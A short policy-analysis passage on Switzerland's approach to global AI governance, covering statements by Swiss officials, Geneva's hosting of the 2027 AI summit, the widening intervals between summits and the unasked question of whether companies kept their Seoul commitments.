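Swiss officials have described their aims in different ways. In February 2026 the Swiss government's *President Parmelin meets Indian Prime Minister Modi in New Delhi* (2026) stressed international law and fundamental rights. At the UN Dialogue in July, the minister in charge, Albert Rösti, spoke for some 40 countries and called for AI governance rooted in human rights. Two days later he said international governance was good if it was "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026). These positions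 are compatible, but the United States would find the last easiest to accept.

Some of what Velasco and colleagues wanted is happening informally. Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates is already due to host in 2028, which gives it about two years' notice, and that Switzerland plans to work with it. But contrary to what they wanted, the gaps between summits have grown. Six months passed between Bletchley and Seoul, nine between Seoul and Paris, and a year between Paris and New Delhi. Geneva will come 16 months after New Delhi, a long time given how quickly frontier models change.

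The Swiss have kept their two priorities broad so that they can respond to new developments. This leaves room to ask which of the 20 companies have kept their Seoul commitments. Governments did not ask this in the Paris statement or the New Delhi declaration, and the plans that Switzerland released in August 2026 do not mention the commitments.
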